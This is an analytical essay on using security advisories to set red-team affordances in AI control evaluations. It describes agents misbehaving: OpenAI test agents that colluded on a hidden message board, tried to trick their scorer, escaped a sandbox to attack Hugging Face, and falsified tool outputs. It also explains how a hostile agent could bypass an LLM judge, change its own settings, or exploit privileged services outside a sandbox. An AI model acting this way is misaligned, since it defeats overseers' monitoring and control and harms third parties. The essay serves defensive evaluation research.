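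OpenClaw accounts for little of the overall rise in reviewed GitHub advisories. Segal and colleagues found 10,492 for 2026 as of September 23, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 in each of the previous three years. Without OpenClaw's 629, the 2026 total would still be more than two and a half times the highest total from those three years.

The type of flaw has changed as well. Trend Micro reports that the share of flaws rated critical has roughly halved. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites Google figures in which high-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, when they were only 3% of the total. Google uses its own risk ratings, so its figures don't contradict Trend Micro's.

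Exploitation has also increased by Google's count, from 10.5 newly exploited flaws a month in 2025 to 18 a month from January to August 2026. VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or more than 80 a month, so the number depends heavily on who is counting. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's July finding that attackers had used about 1% of the flaws found with AI. Many of those flaws had been public for only a few months, so the share may grow.

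Zero Day Clock shows the numbers of published and exploited flaws side by side but doesn't give the ratio between them. More organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the published total without affecting the exploited one. This is another reason to be wary of VulnCheck's exploitation ratio.

Counting by CVE entry or by vendor can also mislead. OX Security, which sells code scanning, traces more than ten critical or high-severity CVE entries to a single design choice in how MCP applications start local servers. Anthropic considers the behavior intended and holds developers responsible for checking the input. gregkh at first thought WordPress had reported nothing in 2026, but its flaws were listed under the names of the companies that make the affected plugins.

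### What OpenClaw users describe

Users discuss problems that never become advisories. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) draws on more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums about OpenClaw, dated January to July 2026. Two language models searched the posts for security concerns and agreed on 1,218 candidates, of which human reviewers kept 162. The researchers also checked 358 GitHub issues with a security label and kept 180, 43 of which were still open. They matched each report to one or more standard weakness types, which gave 521 weaknesses.

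| Category | Weaknesses | Share | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | Open gateways, weak logins, agents exceeding their permissions |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Keys, chats or files visible to the wrong people |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside text that influences the agent or its tools |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | Unsafe skills, plugins and other add-ons |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Credentials stored without protection |
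| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Services open to the internet |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | Loops that use up tokens or storage |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Missing logs, alerts or approvals |

Many of these complaints concern software that worked as designed. A user who leaves the gateway open to the internet has made a configuration mistake, and no new version will correct it. One user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and complained that it then sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another woke up to find the agent had been stuck in a loop and had used about two million tokens in six hours. A third pointed out that without an audit log, nobody could work out afterward what the agent had done. An evaluator designing a monitor would want to know how common missing logs are, but no category of OpenClaw advisory covers them.

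Injection also makes up a larger share of Akhond and colleagues' data than of OpenClaw's advisories, where 2.3% concern the text the model reads. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because Akhond and colleagues' category includes ordinary failures to check input. Those were more common in the GitHub issues, while people on Reddit mostly worried about prompt injection.

The researchers treat the reports as evidence of concerns and did not confirm that anyone could exploit the weaknesses. The paper's title, for example, comes from a user's warning about what a malicious email could do, not an account of an attack. The researchers also acknowledge that public forums leave out company installations, private reports and failures that nobody noticed.

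The totals are probably too low even for those forums. The researchers checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none that belonged in the study, but a sample of that size is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 1.5%. If the models rejected around 24,000 posts, they could have missed as many as 360 at that rate, more than twice the number in the study.

### What public data could and could not correct

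A researcher could fix some of these problems with public data. They could merge duplicates, replace year-only dates with exact ones, and use the descriptions to group entries by cause. The finders' credits could show how far one team's work explains the changing shares in OpenClaw. Comparing Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's 26 command-injection reports with their seven CVE numbers gives a rough idea of what CVE counts omit, at least for the products they tested. For open-source agents, comparing each release with the previous one would uncover some silent fixes, though the researcher would have to recognize security fixes labeled as something else, such as "refactor".

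Testing many products for the same mistake removes much of the effect of popularity. Manifold Security tested for the Git settings flaw this way and found it in both little-known and famous agents. But such a test covers only mistakes that someone has already thought of.

Public data leaves out flaws in internal tools, fixes made on a provider's servers, and reports that vendors and finders kept private. It also lacks the denominators evaluators would need to measure how widespread a flaw is (number of systems), how often agents cross a limit (number of sessions), and how hard a flaw is to find (hours of auditing).

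Suppose researchers found 30 flaws in one agent after 3,000 hours of searching and five in another after 100 hours. The second agent yielded flaws five times as fast, but an evaluator who had only the advisories, and not the search hours, would probably mistake the first for the easier target because it has six times as many advisories.

Advisories don't include session counts or the time researchers spent searching, though vendors may have records of sessions and researchers know roughly how long they searched. Public measures of popularity are a poor substitute. OpenCode's stars show that many people are interested in it, but the sign-in flaw affected only those who ran it on Windows and signed in to a remote MCP server, and there is no public count of them. Information about unsuccessful searches is the hardest to recover. A researcher who spends a month on an agent and finds nothing usually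 has nothing to report, so in the public record that agent looks the same as one nobody has examined.

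## What carries over when the agent is the attacker

Even a complete public record would mostly describe attackers unlike the one in a control evaluation. In most advisories, an outsider must first reach the agent by sending it a message, planting text it will read or getting a user to open a hostile project. A control evaluation starts with a hostile agent that already has the tools, files and credentials its operators gave it. Such an agent can exploit some flaws more easily than an outsider could, but others are of almost no use to it.

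### A Git server and a chat plugin

Much of one flaw in Anthropic's mcp-server-git carries over when the agent is the attacker. The server was supposed to stay inside one repository but, according to the GitLab Advisory Database, it did not check the locations it received in tool calls. The model writes those calls, so an outsider would have to get text in front of the model, get the model to follow it, and rely on the model to pass on the hostile value unchanged. A hostile agent only has to make the call, which removes the outsider's hardest step and leaves the rest of the flaw the same.

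OpenClaw's plugin for Nextcloud Talk accepted a sender's display name as proof of identity, and very little about this flaw carries over when the agent is the attacker. *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) describes a false name that arrives with an incoming message, so the attacker is someone who wants to give the agent instructions. A hostile agent gains nothing by bypassing a check on who may instruct it. If it had its own account on the chat server, it could use the flaw to instruct a second agent, but it would then be an outsider to that agent.

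The severity scores rank the less relevant flaw higher, so an evaluator who started with the highest scores would reach it first. Under CVSS 4.0, the chat flaw scores 9.3, partly because an attacker needs no account on the agent's system and no help from a user. The Git server flaw is rated only medium under the same version.

The Git server flaw was also exploitable long before it was public. According to The Hacker News (2026), researchers reported the server's three flaws to Anthropic in June 2025. Version 2025.12.18 fixed this one about six months later.

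Suwansathit and colleagues offer a more general way to separate the two kinds of flaw, although they designed it for outside attackers. They divide an attack on OpenClaw into six stages:

1. Initial access, in which hostile content enters the system.
2. Context manipulation, in which that content influences what the model does.
3. Execution, in which the agent makes tool calls it would not otherwise have made.
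4. Credential access.
5. Privilege escalation, often by rewriting the rules on what the agent may do.
6. Impact on the computer or beyond it.

A hostile agent starts at the third stage. From there, its position is much like that of an agent that an outsider has manipulated, because in both cases the software receives tool calls that look legitimate and has no information about the intent behind them. The researchers also list the stages at which an attacker could exploit each component: messaging channels only in the first two, which a hostile agent skips, and command approval and the sandbox only in the last two.

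### Advisories about an untrusted model

A few advisories already treat the model as a possible attacker. OpenClaw gives its agent a tool for changing some saved settings, with a guard to protect the others. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains that the guard relied on a handwritten list of forbidden settings. Nobody added newer settings to the list, so the model could change them, and the changes would survive a restart. The fix lets the model change a few harmless settings and blocks changes to all others.

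The description covers a "prompt-injected or otherwise compromised model", which is broad enough to include a model that is hostile without outside influence. In this case, almost everything, including the fix, carries over to a control evaluation.

Ten days earlier, OpenClaw's maintainers had published an advisory about other gaps in the same guard, including settings for the sandbox and MCP servers. GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) explains that they rated that flaw medium because it did not let a remote stranger take over the gateway. They rated the later flaw high because they do not trust the AI model. The ratings may differ partly because the two advisories cover different settings. But the reason for the medium rating is about how hard it would be for an outsider to get in, and a hostile agent is already inside.

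### How many OpenClaw advisories suit a hostile agent

Command approval, tool call execution, and the sandbox are the three OpenClaw components that stand between the model's decisions and the user's computer. The sum of their rows in the table from Suwansathit and colleagues is a rough estimate of how many advisories could matter if the agent were hostile. The gateway is harder to classify, so the table below shows the sum with and without it.

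| Components counted | February 2026 (190 advisories) | April 2026 (470 advisories) |
|---|---|---|
| Command approval, tool calls and sandbox | 103 (54%) | 185 (39%) |
| The same three plus the gateway | 143 (75%) | 306 (65%) |

The three components' share of advisories fell by 15 percentage points between the two snapshots, although the number of advisories rose by 82. Other parts of OpenClaw gained more advisories, so OpenClaw did not necessarily become safer against its own agent.

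Including or excluding the gateway changes the percentage even more. Some gateway flaws require a connection from outside, which a hostile agent may not need. Others require only a tool call from the model, as in the flaw that let a tool send a credential to the wrong gateway. The three core components also have both kinds of flaw, so someone would have to read each advisory to find out how many of the 185 a hostile agent could use. The percentage changes too much with the month and the definition to serve as a weight for choosing affordances.

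The sum also leaves out behavior that OpenClaw allows on purpose. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the default settings let the agent run commands on the user's machine without asking for approval. The 77 command-approval advisories therefore matter only to users who have turned approval on. The project describes approvals as guardrails and recommends sandboxes and separate machines for strong protection.

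By default, an agent outside the sandbox can also read the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway and send them messages. OpenClaw does not count this as a vulnerability, because it treats everything on one gateway as belonging to people who trust one another. The behavior will therefore not appear in any list of vulnerabilities, but it matters to an evaluator worried about several agents cooperating.

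### The argument for worst-case affordances

Evaluators could avoid much of this sorting by giving the red team almost every advantage. Redwood Research, whose researchers wrote the original paper on AI control, defends this approach in *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*. Much of Redwood's work assumes that the AI is always trying to subvert the safety measures, knows exactly which ones are in use, can plan without leaving readable traces, and coordinates with all its copies. It also assumes that the AI can attack at a precisely chosen rate, such as once in 10,000 opportunities.

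One reason is that a good result then covers weaker AIs too. Redwood's author also finds each assumption plausible. For example, a model may know a lot about the organization that runs it, because its training data can include news reports and public accounts of safety failures. Advisories are such accounts. A hostile agent might remember an advisory about its own harness, or look it up, so letting a red team read the advisories is a modest concession.

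Another reason is that these abilities are hard to measure. Suppose evaluators want to know whether copies of a model could settle on the same secret signal without communicating. They might have to train the model on the task to be sure it was trying, and the training could teach it the skill. Testing whether a model can carry out a particular attack is easier, so Redwood Research prefers to measure that ability and assume the model has the others. This also leaves developers less room to argue, wrongly or dishonestly, that their AI is too weak to be dangerous.

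The post compares this to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The author admits that the comparison is imperfect because developers may have more control over what their AI learns.

These evaluations are worst-case in only some respects. The red team is allowed to study typical tasks, practise against the monitor and calculate how often to attack. But it can't see the tasks in the final test, where the model must produce each attack itself. The result is the proportion of attacks that succeed, so one conceivable catastrophic action doesn't count as a complete failure of the safety measures.

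The assumptions also concern knowledge, planning and coordination. None of them gives the AI a way out of a sandbox or past a permission check. Evaluators at the hospital could make all of these assumptions and still not know whether the agent should be able to change its own settings. Advisories are relevant to that question, so the two approaches conflict less than they first seem to.

The author also has doubts and thinks only about half of control research should make these assumptions. They are most useful for rigorous public arguments that an AI is safe, which the author no longer expects AI companies to make. They can also lead evaluators to undervalue measures that are easy to implement. For instance, using one copy of a suspect model to monitor another looks ineffective if evaluators assume the copies can secretly cooperate, but it may work very well if they can't. The first AIs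 capable of causing a catastrophe may also lack some of the assumed abilities.

### The argument for realistic attackers

Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that red teams should be limited to what real attackers could do. They write about people who misuse AI products rather than AIs that work against their operators, but much of their reasoning applies to both.

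Wang and colleagues are mainly concerned about wasted effort. Researchers have spent more than a decade on attacks that fool image classifiers by changing each picture very slightly, and they still haven't solved the problem. Real attackers can make larger changes, and they usually can't inspect the classifier's internals. Even a very good defense against the attacks researchers study would leave out much of what a real attacker might do. Wang and colleagues expect research on agents to be oversimplified in a similar way, because building a realistic environment with websites, machines and network traffic takes so much engineering.

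They also want affordances to be consistent with one another. Someone who has a model's full weights can usually retrain it, so a test that grants the weights but forbids retraining describes an unlikely attacker. Someone who reaches the model through a company's service can't keep trying forever, because the company may notice and close the account. For the hospital, this would mean that a red team allowed to run any command in the agent's environment should also be able to read whatever those commands can reach, but should not get hundreds of failed attempts if a monitor would have reported the first few.

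Some control researchers likewise want evaluations to cover the harnesses that people really use, and have cited a patched advisory in support.

However, realism depends on choosing the right attacker. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) specifies its threat model carefully, but the attacker is an outsider who gets in through prompt injection, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the machine, or a tampered repository. The paper assumes that the agent may make mistakes or be fooled, but is not malicious.

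AgentBouncer uses a language model to judge what a tool is about to do on the computer and blocks anything that seems unsafe. In a test with 340 attacks, 85 goals tried through each of the four routes, it reduced the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. The judge relies partly on the agent's explanation of why it made the tool call. An outsider can influence that explanation only indirectly, but a hostile agent would write it and could make a harmful action sound necessary. The 10.59% is therefore good evidence about the attacks Joos and Pradel set out to stop, but not about how often a hostile agent would succeed.

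### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large number of AI agents broke into another company's systems without an outsider telling them to. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model. It ran the agents in a sandbox meant to be isolated from its own systems and the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

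METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed independent account. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board of their own. About 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

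The agents apparently wanted to pass their test, but many had tasks that could not be solved as intended because of an oversight by the test's designers. They looked for a general way to trick the automatic scorer, and the attack grew out of that effort. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but they joined in because they thought it would help the group's work and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

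The agents got past the isolation between them, the test's separation from the internet, and the protection around another company's servers. Some also tampered with the record of their actions. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent falsified the output of a tool call. The cases METR saw were small, obvious tests, but it could have missed more skilful ones.

The incident allows a partial comparison with Redwood's assumptions.

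| Worst-case assumption | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| The AI is always working against the safety measures | The agents mostly wanted a passing score |
| It plans without leaving readable traces | They discussed their plans in their reasoning and on the message board |
| All its copies follow one strategy | Hundreds cooperated, with some duplicated work and conflicts |
| It knows exactly which safety measures are in use | They wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer |

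Coordination is the closest match. An evaluator who lets several copies of a model work together can now cite a real case, although these agents needed a channel that their operators could in principle have watched. On the other three points, the agents fell well short of the worst case. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. This fits the Redwood author's expectation that some dangerous AIs will appear before all the worst-case assumptions hold.

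A threat model based on earlier attacks would still have missed a lot. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest of the group, and one agent assigned work to hundreds of other agents. A red team whose members each tried to complete a separate task would not have found what the group found. METR thinks that even very long-lived agents of similar ability could not have reached some of the milestones alone.

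The incident is weaker evidence about how an ordinary coding agent would behave. These agents were in a hacking test with fewer safeguards than usual, and the internal model was responsible for most of the activity. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of it. The users' bug reports come from conditions closer to everyday use and also describe agents crossing limits without an outsider's help, though on a far smaller scale.

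The investigation also has limits. The researchers had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and the agents often made mistakes. OpenAI set the scope, which ended on July 13, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

### Flaws that were not on any list

The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a package-storage program that OpenAI ran on its own computers. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, confirms in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that OpenAI's models found the flaws and that it released a fix after OpenAI reported them. JFrog says that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event.

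No list of patched flaws could have included these beforehand. If evaluators had used such a list at the start of July to decide what a red team could do, they would have found no entry that justified allowing this sandbox escape. A few weeks later they would have found one, but updated installations would already have had the fix.

The message board poses a different problem for anyone relying on advisories, because a maker may never write an advisory about behavior that is part of a program's design. METR understands that Artifactory was not designed to keep its users' activity apart. The agents used it in a way its makers had not intended, but they needed only the permissions for installing packages. OpenClaw's default messaging between agents is a similar case.

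The argument for realistic attackers has some force here because finding new flaws takes resources. JFrog estimates that the whole chain of events took 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip). A single agent maintaining a hospital's appointment software would have nothing close to that. However, it might need only one unknown flaw, and finding one will probably take fewer resources as models improve.

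Old advisories are more useful for showing which kinds of boundary fail than for the specific exploits they describe. The flaws in Artifactory were new, but the setup was a familiar one in which a more privileged program outside the sandbox accepted requests from the confined agents. Pillar Security's finding about Docker involved the same setup in three coding agents. An evaluator who knew that pattern would have had a reason to examine Artifactory, even if it had no recorded flaws.

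No published control evaluation appears to have used security advisories to set its red team's affordances. In the closest work, Zhang and colleagues used OpenClaw's advisories to test code scanners, and He and colleagues suggest that their MCP dataset could help evaluate defenses, but neither involves a hostile agent. Nobody seems to have run the same evaluation with affordances taken from advisories and with affordances chosen by argument, so we don't know how much the results would differ.
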